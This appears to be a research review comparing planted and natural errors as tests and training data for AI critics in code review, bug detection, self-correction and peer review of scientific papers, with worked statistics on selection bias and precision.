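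The same study also gave Haiku a better test on natural problems, the Martian Code Review Benchmark, which has 50 real pull requests and 136 comments that people selected as correct. Haiku reproduced 41.2% of these comments with a precision of 32.6%, for an F1 of 0.364. This is more than five times its score of 0.066 on the automatically labelled changes, although the projects and the judge were also different. Much of the drop to 0.066 was therefore probably due to the labels and the way the study presented the changes. Even 0.364 is far below Haiku's 0.847 on five-line mutations, so a critic that does well on those may still do much worse on whole changes. But we can't tell from the study how much of that difference is due to the bugs being natural.

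Other planted sets contain clues that could by themselves make the errors easier to find. *OpenAnt* (2026) reports, citing earlier work, that models that detect security flaws were 10.5% more accurate on average on synthetic collections such as Juliet than on real-world ones. Juliet's file names reveal the type of flaw, and its contents are public, so models may have trained on them. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested AI reviewers on scientific papers, and all of them did worse on real mistakes than on planted contradictions, some of which may have been worded unnaturally.

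### How errors get into the test

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI found that human contractors had more trouble catching bugs that other contractors had planted in ChatGPT's code than catching the natural bugs in the comparison set. A rater had already caught each of the natural bugs, while the planted bugs had to be ones that a model critic would sometimes miss. Selecting bugs in these ways can make either type look harder to catch.

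Suppose there are 100 bugs, half easy and half subtle. Every reviewer catches an easy bug 90% of the time and a subtle one 10% of the time, so true recall is 50%. The table shows how a second reviewer would score if an evaluator built the test from only some of these bugs.

| Bugs in the test | Easy | Subtle | Second reviewer's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Those the first reviewer caught | 45 | 5 | 82% |
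| Those the first reviewer missed | 5 | 45 | 18% |
| Those the first reviewer missed at least once in three attempts | about 14 | about 50 | 27% |

For example, the first reviewer catches 45 of the easy bugs and 5 of the subtle ones. If these 50 become the test, the second reviewer catches 90% of the 45 and 10% of the 5, for a total of 41, or 82%. OpenAI's natural bugs entered its test in roughly this way, while its rule for planted bugs was closer to the last row. An evaluator who compared 82% with 27% might conclude that planted bugs are much harder to catch, even though both tests draw on the same 100 bugs.

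The calculation assumes that bugs subtle to one reviewer are also subtle to the next. If a bug's difficulty for one were unrelated to its difficulty for the other, the second reviewer's recall would be 50% in every row. OpenAI used a model to filter its bugs, and people also found them hard, so the model and people presumably share some weaknesses. But the contractors were also trying to write subtle bugs, which could have made them hard for people even without the filter.

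Natural bugs can also be selected for difficulty. Bugs that programmers fix in published projects have often passed code review and been discovered because the program failed for a user. A test built from such fixes resembles the third row of the table, where recall is 18%. A test built from raters' complaints about ChatGPT answers also uses natural errors, but it is biased in the opposite direction.

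Finding bugs with tests avoids selecting for the ones a reader notices or misses. *RTLReviewBench* did this for both of its sets, which is a large part of why its comparison is more convincing than the others. OpenAI did the same in its experiment on competition programming. Tests still bias the sample by leaving out every bug they can't detect. The natural bugs in *RTLReviewBench* also came from older open models, and stronger models might make mistakes that are harder to find.

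### Identical errors at different steps

Planted errors can match natural ones more closely in arithmetic, where a natural mistake can be reproduced exactly. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to recognize planted errors in worked solutions to multiplication and Sudoku problems. In one example, a wrong carry makes the sum of 9,872 and 86,380 equal 106,252 instead of 96,252. The models learned to follow such a step with a fixed phrase admitting the mistake.

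To get natural errors, Wu and colleagues trained another copy of each model only on correct solutions and collected its mistakes. They cut each solution off just after its first error and checked whether the model trained on planted errors detected it.

| Model and task | Planted errors recognized | Natural errors recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
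| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

The planted multiplication errors were individually realistic, but in training the inserter chose at random which steps to put them in. For each of 100 solutions containing a natural error, the researchers generated 10,000 planted errors at the same step. In at least 95% of cases, one of them matched the natural error exactly.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models' natural errors depend on context in a way the planted ones don't. A simple version of this can produce a large gap in detection rates. Suppose a solution has ten steps, one of which is hard for the model. The model catches 95% of errors at the ordinary steps and 20% at the hard one. If the inserter chooses steps at random, the model catches 87.5% of planted errors. But nearly all of the model's own errors would occur at the hard step, where it catches only 20%, even if the planted and natural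 errors contain the same wrong numbers.

The models had trained on errors from the same inserter, so part of the gap probably reflects that training. They were also tiny by current standards, at 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. But the same concern applies to larger critics when the critic is a version of the model that wrote the work, because a step that model got wrong may be hard for the critic too.

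In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested models on mistakes they had made and left uncorrected in their own answers. When Tsui presented these mistakes as if a user had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models had already missed these errors once, so we should expect a low rate under the selection argument. Tsui points out that the models may also have lacked the knowledge to correct many of them.

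Tsui used planted errors to isolate the effect of apparent authorship. He put the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own answer, and compared how often the model still reached the right result. Across 14 open models, the success rate was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own answer. At that rate, a model that recovered from 80% of errors in a user's message would recover from about 28% of the same errors in its own answer. An evaluator who presents planted errors as someone else's work and natural ones as the critic's own could therefore make planted errors seem easier to find, even if the errors were identical.

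Planted errors can also vary in difficulty at the same step, depending on what the inserter changes. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) added either 1 or 101 to the same number in a solution. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 all reached the correct answer more often after the larger error. These models are now old, and a model can reach the right answer without reporting the mistake.

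### Whose natural errors?

A critic may also do better on one author's natural errors than on another's. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had four models grade 224 answers by high-school students and 224 by language models to the same 14 mathematics problems, and experts graded both sets for comparison. The researchers had prompted the models that wrote answers to respond as students would, so the models' mistakes are not clearly natural, but nobody inserted errors into finished solutions.

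Gemini 3 Pro's grade differed from the experts' by at least two points on 28.7% of the students' answers and 12.8% of the models' answers. The other three graders also did worse on the students' answers, by 5 to 14 percentage points. On a sample of 50 student answers, a second human marker never differed from the first by two points or more, so unclear marking rules don't explain the high error rates. Changing the style of the answers did not close the gap between students' and models' answers.

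Grading is a different task from finding errors, and the answers were matched by problem but not by the mistakes they contained. Even so, a test built from models' failed attempts may overestimate how well a critic handles people's work. Models wrote all the natural bugs in the 42-design comparison, so its 94.4% recall may not apply to bugs written by human engineers.

### What the comparisons hold fixed

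| Comparison | Held fixed | Left to vary | Easier for the reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RTLReviewBench* | Design, specification and correct version | Size and type of mistake | Planted bugs |
| *Bigger Isn't Always Better* | Models and instructions | Topic, length, type of bug and method of labelling | Planted bugs |
| McAleese and colleagues, human reviewers | General source of the code | Task, severity and method of selection | Natural bugs |
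| Wu and colleagues | Type of problem and format of solution | Steps at which the errors occur | Planted errors |
| Mao and colleagues | Mathematics problems and human marking | Length and type of mistake | Model-written answers |

None of these comparisons controls for difficulty. An evaluator can match planted and natural errors by the number of lines changed, the number of tests that fail and the harm done to the program, but not by how often critics catch them, because that is what is being compared.

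Qi and colleagues' 700 pairs of planted and historical bugs would suit part of this. An evaluator could run one critic on both bugs in each pair, with the fixes hidden, to see whether the gap remains when the project is the same and the size is similar. The historical bugs are known only because they were discovered, so the evaluator would also need to record whether a reviewer, a test or a user found each one.

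## What have planted errors shown about reviewers of scientific papers?

Medical journal editors have planted errors in manuscripts to find out how much their reviewers miss. In 1998, William Baxt and colleagues wrote up a fictitious trial of a migraine treatment, put 10 major and 13 minor errors into it, and sent it to reviewers for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The 203 who replied found about a third of the major errors, and 68% of them did not notice that the results did not support the conclusions. Reviewers who recommended accepting the paper found 17% of the major errors, while those who recommended rejecting it found 39%.

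In the same year, Fiona Godlee and colleagues at the *BMJ* added eight weaknesses to a paper that was about to be published and sent it to 420 reviewers. They tested whether reviewers do better when they can't see the authors' names or when they have to sign their reports. Neither made a significant difference. The 221 reviewers who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses, and 16% mentioned none.

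*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports the largest of these trials. The researchers randomly assigned 607 *BMJ* reviewers to one of two kinds of training or to a control group, and sent them three accepted papers with nine major and five minor errors added. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors (29% to 33%), according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a critical article about peer review. Both kinds of training helped at first, but ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes open publishing in biology, notes that the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. Cochrane, which pools medical evidence, concludes only that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

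These rates probably make the reviewers look less useful than they were. A reviewer who finds one fatal flaw has little reason to list eight more. In the study by Schroter and colleagues, the error that reviewers caught most often was a biased way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. A reviewer might have reported only that one error out of nine and still given the editor enough reason to reject the paper.

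### Deletions that no reviewer noticed

AI reviewers now catch a larger share of the errors planted for them, but the 2026 studies did not test human referees on the same altered papers, so the AI and human rates can't be compared directly.

Litvak started from a list of 62 kinds of error in experimental psychology, covering statistics, measurement, causal claims and generalisation, and planted ten errors in each of his ten papers. His first errors were so basic that the models caught almost all of them. He made them harder to catch, mainly by deleting text. For example, he removed from one paper a statistical transformation required for meta-analysis (pooling results from earlier studies), and from another the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main outcome.

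On the new set, the best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 errors. Different models missed different errors, so the general-purpose models together caught 91, and adding two commercial reviewers, Refine.ink and Reviewer3, raised the total to 93. Running the same model three times didn't bring the same gain. Refine.ink caught 57 errors at about $50 per paper, compared with 30 cents for GPT-5.5, but it found the most errors that no other system caught. Pooling also gives the reader more comments to go through. The eleven set-ups on Litvak's leaderboard wrote 3,641 comments, including duplicates, or about 364 per paper.

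For one of the seven deletions that every system missed, Litvak removed the statements that the researchers had registered their plans in advance and reported all their measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without these statements, a reader can't rule out that the researchers measured many outcomes and published only the one that worked. A reviewer can find a contradiction by comparing two passages, but to find an omission it has to know what a paper of that kind should contain. Litvak cites an earlier test, AbsenceBench, in which models did badly at identifying deleted passages even when they had both the original and the edited document.

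Some omissions may not be errors. Many sound papers lack a statement that the researchers reported every measure, and authors can find requests for more detail tiresome. Nguyen and colleagues used a model to sort 283 comments that users of their public reviewing tool had voted down, and it classed 43 as unreasonable requests for detail. A reviewer trained to avoid such requests might do worse on Litvak's deletions. Litvak also spot-checked the planted errors instead of verifying all 100 by hand, and he doesn't report what share of all the deletions the systems caught.

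### Subtle, clear and blatant errors

Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors in 15 astrophysics preprints and 15 machine-learning preprints, all posted after the tested models' training data ended. They kept one copy of each paper unaltered and made three altered copies, each with one error in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one of a general kind. Each type of error was subtle in one copy, clear in another and blatant in the third. One paper had too few equations, so there were 357 errors in total instead of 360.

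One of the papers reported a speed-up of about 200 times, from 13 hours to 4 minutes. The language model that inserted the errors changed 4 minutes to 6, which would be a speed-up of only 130 times. In another paper, it replaced the standard relativity formula γ² = 1/(1 − v²) with γ² = 1/√(1 − v²). A blatant citation error turned an upper limit on the energy of cosmic-ray protons into a lower limit.

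A panel of three models from different companies decided by majority vote whether each review had found each error. If the panel was split or unsure, one of the three judged the case again with the full paper. One of the researchers also judged 132 of these cases, all from a single paper, without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with the panel on 127. In the other five, the panel had counted an error as found and the researcher had not, so the panel may slightly overcount the errors found.

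The table gives average catch rates for all the reviewers except two small open models, which caught almost nothing.

| Error type | Astrophysics: subtle | Clear | Blatant | Machine learning: subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 8.7% | 13.1% | 24.3% | 21.5% | 31.1% | 51.9% |
| Numbers | 53.6% | 58.7% | 72.0% | 57.0% | 69.6% | 71.1% |
| Mathematics | 47.3% | 40.4% | 59.3% | 54.8% | 58.5% | 64.4% |
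| General | 53.5% | 41.0% | 69.3% | 71.1% | 45.2% | 80.7% |

Reviewers caught blatant errors most often, but they found subtle general errors more easily than clear ones. The subtle ones included typos, such as "affect" for "effect", while a clear one might be a reference to preliminary checks that appear nowhere else in the paper. A typo does less harm than invented evidence, but it is easier to spot. The severity scale therefore mixes how harmful an error is with how easy it is to notice.

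*Beyond Imitation* defines an error's severity by its place in the paper's argument. Its inserter maps a paper's claims and evidence as a network, then contradicts points at different distances from a main claim. It produced 1,164 contradictions from 257 conference papers. The best reviewer, the study's own Multi-Layered Review (MLR), caught more than 70% of contradictions of main claims, and every system generally caught fewer as the distance grew. That is reassuring if distance measures importance, but contradictions of main claims could also be easier to notice regardless of their importance, because papers tend to repeat those claims in the abstract, introduction and conclusion, so an altered one conflicts with more of the text.

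The planted errors themselves may explain some of the low rates for citations in the table. In one "subtle" case, Zubeldia and colleagues' inserter deleted "Schechter-like" from "the Schechter-like parametric model introduced in" a cited paper. The new sentence is vaguer but still true, and a good reviewer could reasonably ignore it. The program that approved the edits checked that each one changed the text and that the paper still compiled, which doesn't establish that the result was wrong.

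Other citation errors are impossible to confirm without the cited paper. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, has to retrieve cited papers, and it caught 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics. Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, had the same archive and operating instructions but never retrieved a paper, and it caught 26.7%. In machine learning, Claude Code caught 60.0% and Skepthical 53.3%. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models' existing knowledge covered more of the machine-learning literature. They also classed 14 of the 45 machine-learning citation errors as detectable from general knowledge of the field, compared with 4 of 45 in astrophysics. This difference may be partly due to the use of different models to plant the errors, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in astrophysics and Gemini 3.1 Pro in machine learning.

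### Why the catch rates differ so much

Nguyen and colleagues covered a wider range of subjects, with 74 papers from eight fields including econometrics, genomics and particle physics. They tested the most expensive models on 24 of the papers. The best pairing of model and review system was GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview, which reads a paper one passage at a time while keeping a running summary of definitions and claims. It caught 71.6% of the planted errors, compared with 59.8% when GPT-5.5 reviewed the whole paper from a single prompt. Six models in OpenAIReview together caught 83.3%.

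The 71.6% is close to the best results in Litvak's test and in Zubeldia and colleagues' astrophysics papers. This agreement is largely a coincidence, so it isn't good evidence that AI reviewers now catch about 70% of errors. Other studies report much lower rates, and each of these figures depends on choices that the evaluator could have made differently.

| Study | Planted errors | Selection for difficulty | What counted as a catch | Best single system |
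|---|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak | 100 in ten papers | Replaced a first set that was too easy | A model judge found a precise match | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 357 in 30 papers | Three planned levels of severity | Most of three model judges agreed | 70.6% in astrophysics, 81.1% in machine learning |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Four types in 24 papers | Removed apparent typos and harmless edits | The comment quoted the passage and explained the error | 71.6% |
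| Xi and colleagues | 713, one per paper | Removed errors that the inserter could find | One of ten passages overlapped the error, or a model judge accepted it | 39.1% |
| Fang and colleagues | 115, one per paper | None described | The review listed the error as a weakness | 27% |

The filter used by Xi and colleagues explains much of their low figure. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each planted errors that undermined a paper's main claims. A fresh copy of each model then judged which of that model's errors were too easy, and tried to find the rest after being told that someone had broken a claim. The researchers discarded every error it found. Only 39% of Gemini's errors and 7% of GPT-5's survived these steps. GPT-5 still had the highest catch rate on the final set, but the filter made the test harder for these two models than for the others, because each had already missed the remaining errors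 it had planted. Gemini, which had planted 448 of the 713 errors, finished last, but it also came last after the researchers adjusted the ranking for confounding factors.

The low catch rates in *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) have other causes. The study tested reviewers on papers from an earlier collection by Dycke and Gurevych, each with one planted flaw in the reasoning that links its findings, results and conclusions. ProReviewer, a trained model with 8 billion parameters, caught 27% of the flaws, and the next best system, which used a model with 397 billion parameters, caught 21%. None of the reviewers in this comparison used a leading commercial model. A flaw also counted as caught only if the final review listed it as a weakness. ProReviewer sometimes recorded a flaw in its working notes but left it out of the review, so the score also depends on whether a reviewer reports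 the flaws it finds.

The choice of model can matter more than any of this, even with the same errors. When Zubeldia and colleagues asked for a referee report in a single sentence, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%.

Instructions can have almost as large an effect. Claude Code caught 28.8% of the astrophysics errors with the one-sentence request and 61.0% with detailed instructions. The model and tools were the same, but with the detailed instructions it wrote and ran 21 programs to check calculations, whereas with the short request it only read the paper and replied. A 471-word prompt that named the four types of planted error and gave brief examples produced about three quarters of the improvement, but nobody could write such a prompt for a paper with unknown flaws.

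Results for broad types of error don't generalize well between studies. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 with OpenAIReview caught 85.2% of errors in experimental design and analysis but only 47.3% of small changes to formulas and numbers. In Zubeldia and colleagues' test on astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 caught 73.8% of mathematical errors and 80.0% of numerical ones, given only a one-sentence prompt. Nguyen and colleagues ran their models without extended reasoning, which may have hurt the models' performance most on calculations.

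Some of their small changes may not have been errors, either. The researchers examined 40 planted errors, ten of each type, and judged 33 valid, two invalid and five ambiguous. The doubtful cases were mostly altered numbers and empirical claims. If the same share of all their planted errors (82.5%) were valid and the reviewer got no credit for the others, a score of 71.6% would mean it caught 87% of the valid ones. This is a rough upper estimate, because the 40 errors weren't a simple random sample and a judge could credit a comment on a doubtful change. In a similar check, Xi and colleagues judged 110 of 118 errors valid.

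A low score can also reflect a decision to report few problems. Reviewer3, which reports only a few high-priority problems, came last in Litvak's test and caught 26.5% of the errors planted by Nguyen and colleagues, fewer than most of the models caught when given a single prompt. An author who wants the five most important criticisms might still prefer it.

### Errors that authors have acknowledged

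Collections of real errors in papers tend to have poor answer keys. For example, WithdrarXiv contains papers that their authors withdrew from the arXiv preprint archive, with notes giving their reasons. Xi and colleagues point out that these notes often don't identify the exact error, and that many of the papers have never been peer reviewed, so they may contain other errors. The notes are also public, so a reviewer with web access could look up the answer.

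Guijin Son and colleagues (2025) took more care with the labels. They used withdrawn papers and comments from PubPeer, a site where readers report problems in published work, and people annotated 91 errors in 83 papers. OpenAI's o3, the best model they tested, found 21.1% of them. That result is about eighteen months old, so it is weak evidence about current reviewers. It also can't be compared with the 71% rates for planted errors, because those come from much stronger models.

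*Beyond Imitation* allows a fairer comparison, because it ran the same four reviewing systems on its planted contradictions and on withdrawn papers. A model judge scored the reviews under a strict rule, which required the review to match the author's reason for withdrawal exactly, and a looser rule, which required only a similar concern.

| Reviewing system | Withdrawn papers, exact match | Withdrawn papers, similar concern |
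|---|---|---|
| MLR | 16.1% | 26.1% |
| AI Reviewer | 9.0% | 13.7% |
| AgentReview | 5.7% | 18.5% |
| LLM-Review | 2.4% | 5.2% |

One author withdrew a paper "due to a flaw in Lemma 9". MLR's review said the paper had not convincingly established Lemmas 7 and 9, and singled out the algorithm in Lemma 9. The judge did not accept this as an exact match. The review may have identified the actual flaw or only expressed general doubt about a difficult proof, and the author's note is too brief to tell which.

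MLR came first among the four systems on both planted and real errors, but its lead was much smaller on real errors. It caught four times as many planted contradictions of main claims as the next system, but only 1.8 times as many real errors under the strict matching rule and 1.4 times as many under the looser one. Second place on real errors depends on the matching rule. The percentages are consistent with a set of 211 papers. If that was the set, AI Reviewer led AgentReview by 19 papers to 12 under the strict rule, too small a difference to rank them with confidence.

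All four systems did worse on the withdrawn papers, but this doesn't show that natural errors are harder to find in general. The planted contradictions were in machine-learning papers, which these systems were designed to review, while most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics. A reviewer can also find a planted contradiction by comparing parts of the paper, but may have to work through a whole proof to find a false step. In a check of 50 contradictions, human raters thought 34% didn't fit smoothly with the sentences around them, so awkward wording may have made some easier to spot. The comparison between systems is also flawed because MLR used Claude models and the others used OpenAI's. With the same Claude model, LLM-Review did considerably better on the planted errors, but still not as well as MLR.

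Nguyen and colleagues made a less direct comparison, using unaltered papers. They paired well-received conference papers with poorly received ones, based on citations, acceptance decisions and referees' scores, and measured how often an AI reviewer made more comments on the weaker paper. A reviewer that commented at random would score 50%.

| Reviewer | Planted errors caught | Weaker paper drew more comments |
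|---|---|---|
| OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 83% |
| OpenAIReview with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.8% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a single prompt | 31.0% | 80% |
| Reviewer3 | 26.5% | 80% |

The same reviewer comes first on both measures, but the order below it changes. OpenAIReview raised DeepSeek's recall on planted errors by almost 25 percentage points but made its comment counts a much worse guide to which paper was weaker. With OpenAIReview, DeepSeek wrote an average of 12 comments on the stronger papers and 14 on the weaker ones. Writing many comments on every paper may raise recall but make good and bad papers harder to tell apart. The comment-count measure is indirect, since referees can reject a paper for being unoriginal even if it contains no errors.

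## Does training on planted errors help with natural ones?

Training a critic takes far more errors than testing one, and natural errors with reliable labels are scarce. Researchers who built neural networks to find bugs therefore planted most of their training examples. By 2022, these detectors often scored above 90% on tests with bugs planted the same way. But on real software projects, fewer than one in ten of their warnings pointed to a real bug.

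He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, blamed distribution shift, a difference between the examples a critic is trained or tested on and those it is used on. They separated two causes by changing one detector's test in two steps. The detector looked for places where a Python function uses the wrong variable. Half the functions in its training set, and half in its original test, contained a planted bug of this kind.

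The researchers first replaced the planted bugs in the test with real ones from GitHub, which lowered the detector's precision by 7% and its recall by 56%. To reflect how rare bugs are in real projects, they then added a large amount of correct code, and precision fell to 3%. The planted bugs had mainly inflated recall, while the even split between buggy and correct code had inflated precision.

### When most code is correct

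Precision depends on how common bugs are, even if the detector stays the same. If a detector catches a share r of the bugs and wrongly flags a share f of the correct code, and a share b of all the code is buggy, then:

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose a detector catches 90% of bugs, wrongly flags 10% of correct functions, and reads 20,000 functions.

| Share of functions with a bug | Bugs caught | False alarms | Precision |
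|---|---|---|---|
| One in 2 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
| One in 10 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 50% |
| One in 100 | 180 | 1,980 | 8.3% |
| One in 2,000 | 9 | 1,999 | 0.4% |

The last row is close to an estimate that He and colleagues cite for real code. To reach 90% precision when one function in 100 has a bug, this detector would have to flag no more than about one correct function in 1,000. Training on more realistic bugs would achieve that only if it also made the detector much better at recognizing correct code.

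### Planted bugs first, then real ones

To remedy this, He and colleagues trained the detector in two phases. For wrong-variable bugs, it first learned from 147,409 correct functions and an equal number with planted bugs. It then trained on 626 real bugs and 118,888 functions with no known bug. The test set came from other projects and contained 336 real bugs and 61,539 other functions. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

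| Training | Real bugs found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs in half the functions | 119 | about 3,350 | 3.4% |
| Planted and real bugs mixed together | 81 | about 1,350 | 5.7% |
| Real bugs only, at a realistic frequency | 0 | 0 | None |
| Planted bugs, then rarer planted bugs | 21 | 38 | 35.6% |
| Planted bugs, then real bugs at a realistic frequency | 46 | 25 | 64.8% |

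The detector in the top row wrongly flagged only about 5% of the correct functions, but these false alarms still far outnumbered the real bugs. The full remedy removed almost all of the false alarms but lowered recall from 35% to 14%. Some of this is just greater caution, which the researchers could also have achieved by raising the detector's threshold for a warning. But average precision, which takes all thresholds into account, was three to four times higher with the two phases than with planted bugs alone.

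Bugs were equally rare in the last two rows, so comparing them shows what the real bugs contributed. Using real bugs in the second phase more than doubled the number found and reduced false alarms. The planted bugs helped most clearly with another type of error, the use of a wrong operator. A detector trained only on real operator bugs found 26% of those in the test, while one trained first on planted bugs and then on real ones found 44%, with slightly higher precision. So planted bugs helped with natural ones, but mainly as preparation for training on a few hundred real examples.

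He and colleagues also ran their detectors on new projects and read 100 warnings for each type of bug. Of the wrong-variable warnings, 50 were bugs and ten were lesser problems, such as unused variables. Only 17 of the swapped-argument warnings were bugs and 80 were false alarms, so the remedy worked better for some types of bug than for others.

### Models that failed to correct themselves

Planted errors have been less successful at teaching models to correct their own work. Wu and colleagues, whose detection rates were discussed earlier, tried to teach this skill without reinforcement learning, which is expensive. Their models multiplied four-digit numbers and solved four-by-four Sudoku puzzles in which at least one empty cell always had only one possible number.

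In the training data, 80% of the solutions were correct and the rest contained one to four planted errors. The models were trained to admit each error and then write the correct step, but not to write the wrong step, so that they would not learn to make the error. On 1,000 new problems, this raised multiplication accuracy by less than 5% compared with training on correct solutions alone. It raised Sudoku accuracy by roughly 10% for two of the three models and made no difference for the third.

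By those detection rates, the models missed most natural errors, even in Sudoku, which was supposed to be easier because checking a move takes less work than finding one.

Qwen2.5 did better at noticing errors in multiplication, but often failed to correct them. It corrected 99% of planted errors and only 40% of natural ones. Out of 100 natural errors, it missed 22 and noticed 38 without correcting them. Sometimes it acknowledged the mistake and then repeated the same wrong step. It is unclear how often this happened. The paper attributes a quarter of all failed corrections to such repeats in one place, which would be about 15 of these 60, but elsewhere describes them as almost always what happened when a model noticed an error without correcting it.

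Wu and colleagues suggest that a model may learn to check a step without learning to use the result of the check. They also argue that their findings help explain why reinforcement learning works better, since it lets a model practise on its own errors. But they did not train any models with reinforcement learning, so their experiment doesn't test this.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) combined reinforcement learning with planted errors. Accuracy was 43% higher than after ordinary reinforcement learning when a wrong solution appeared as the model's own earlier answer, and 60% higher when it appeared as the user's mistake. These results are more encouraging, but a model can do well on this test by ignoring the wrong solution and starting again, without finding the error as a critic must.

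### Critics tested on natural errors

The most realistic recent test of a critic trained on planted errors uses peer reviews. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained models to detect reviews that misstate the paper under review. In one natural error, a reviewer asked why the authors had chosen a threshold of 0.5, when the paper stated 0.2. A language model planted all the training errors in reviews from one AI conference. For the test, two experts read 1,161 real reviews from another conference, without seeing any model's verdicts, and found errors in 20.

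| Critic | Trained on planted errors? | Flawed reviews flagged, of 20 | Other reviews flagged, of 1,141 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 14 | 388 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 16 | 264 | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B | No | 19 | 337 | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 20 | 252 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 17 | 3 | 85% |

After training, Qwen3-32B's false alarms fell from 337 to 252. This is better evidence that the training helped than the result Lin and colleagues emphasize, which is that the trained model caught every error. The untrained version missed only one, and a difference of one or two catches out of 20 could easily be chance. The critic also only had to flag the review, so it may have flagged some reviews for the wrong reason.

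Precision was still only 7%, mostly because errors were rare. On a set of reviews from the same conference, about half of which contained planted errors, Qwen3-32B had a precision of 87% and a recall of 85% after the same training. This implies that it flagged about 13% of the unaltered reviews. Even if the planted errors had been so realistic that it kept those rates on the real reviews, its precision there would have been only about 10%.

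Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, tested whether training on planted errors carries over to a different subject. They planted errors in chains of formal logic, used an automatic prover to check that each altered step was invalid, and recalculated the later steps so that the error carried forward. Training a small Llama model on 5,000 of these examples raised its F1 score on natural errors in mathematics from 4.1 to 10.0 out of 100. Training on 20,000 raised it to 19.2, which is still too low for the critic to be much use. The steady rise suggests that the model learned something general about invalid steps, but its starting score was so low that it may also have been learning how to do the task at all.

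The self-play critic from Chen and colleagues did much better, but before training on planted errors it had learned from about 21,800 critiques of mathematical steps that people had labelled, including natural errors. On one test set, two rounds against the inserter then raised the share of natural errors it caught from 74.2% to 76.9%, and the share of correct steps it accepted from 67.8% to 74.8%. As with the peer-review critics, the larger gain was in fewer false alarms. Chen and colleagues also used the finished critic to reject bad steps while other models solved problems, which raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on 500 mathematics problems from 47.0% to 54.5%. They didn't report the same experiment with the critic before self-play, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from the planted errors.

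For code, *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small critic on mutants of short Python programs. The critic must either call a program correct or give an input on which it fails. Running the program shows whether the input works, so no judge is needed. Calling a program correct earns 0.3 whether or not it is, and an invalid input earns nothing. If a valid input earns 1, reporting a bug has a higher expected reward only when the critic has more than a 30% chance of giving a valid input, which discourages wild guesses. But half of the held-out programs are buggy, and their bugs are also planted, so the test can't show how the critic would do on natural ones.

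### A shortcut that also works on real bugs

A critic trained on planted errors can do well on natural ones without having learned to recognize the errors. In *RXSynth*, Eslamloo and Roy (2026) had a model write 4,275 pairs of buggy and repaired Java methods based on 170 real pairs, then trained two small neural networks to pick the buggy version from each pair. On real pairs, the networks were right 70.4% and 74.8% of the time, which looks like successful transfer.

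But repairs often add code, such as a check for a missing value, and a rule that picked the shorter version as the buggy one was right 84.7% of the time. On the 36 real pairs in which the repair didn't make the code longer, the trained networks did about as well as guessing. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were still right more than 94% of the time, so it was possible to recognize these bugs.

When a trained detector was given only one version of a method, it did badly whether its training bugs were real or planted. It rated a random buggy method as more suspicious than a random repaired one only 55% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. More realistic planted bugs would probably not have helped much. The detector may have needed the surrounding code.

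### What separates the successes from the failures

Natural examples seem to help most when models train on them separately from the planted ones. The detector built by He and colleagues improved little when its few hundred real bugs were mixed with nearly 150,000 planted ones, and far more when it trained on the real bugs in a second phase. Chen and colleagues used the opposite order. In anchored self-play, a small reference set of mostly natural bugs also improved repair. But Lin and colleagues found some transfer without any natural errors in the training, as did Chi and Wang, so natural examples are not strictly necessary.

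The choice of planted errors also matters. Eslamloo and Roy cite work by Alrashedy and colleagues in which training on a small set of planted bugs, selected because they resembled real ones, worked better than training on a larger unfiltered set. For repair, where false alarms don't arise, Sonwane and colleagues got better results from accidental bugs than from deliberate ones.

Wu and colleagues' models had a particularly hard task because they had to catch errors made by near-copies of themselves and then immediately redo the step, which they may have lacked the skill to do correctly. Judging finished work from the same base model may be easier. When Chi and Wang's critics chose the best of eight solutions their own base models had written to logic problems, average scores rose from 52.8% to 59.1% for Llama and from 56.7% to 61.5% for Qwen. Rival critics trained on other data reached 57.5%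 and 61.0%, so training on planted errors was only slightly better.

The strength of the model may matter more than any of these differences. The critics that gained were fairly small models, except for CriticGPT, which did worse on natural bugs when OpenAI left tampered code out of its training. In the peer-review test, Claude Opus 4.7 raised 3 false alarms without any special training, while the best of the trained critics raised 252. Lin and colleagues did not train a model that strong on their planted errors, so their results don't show whether the training would have improved it.
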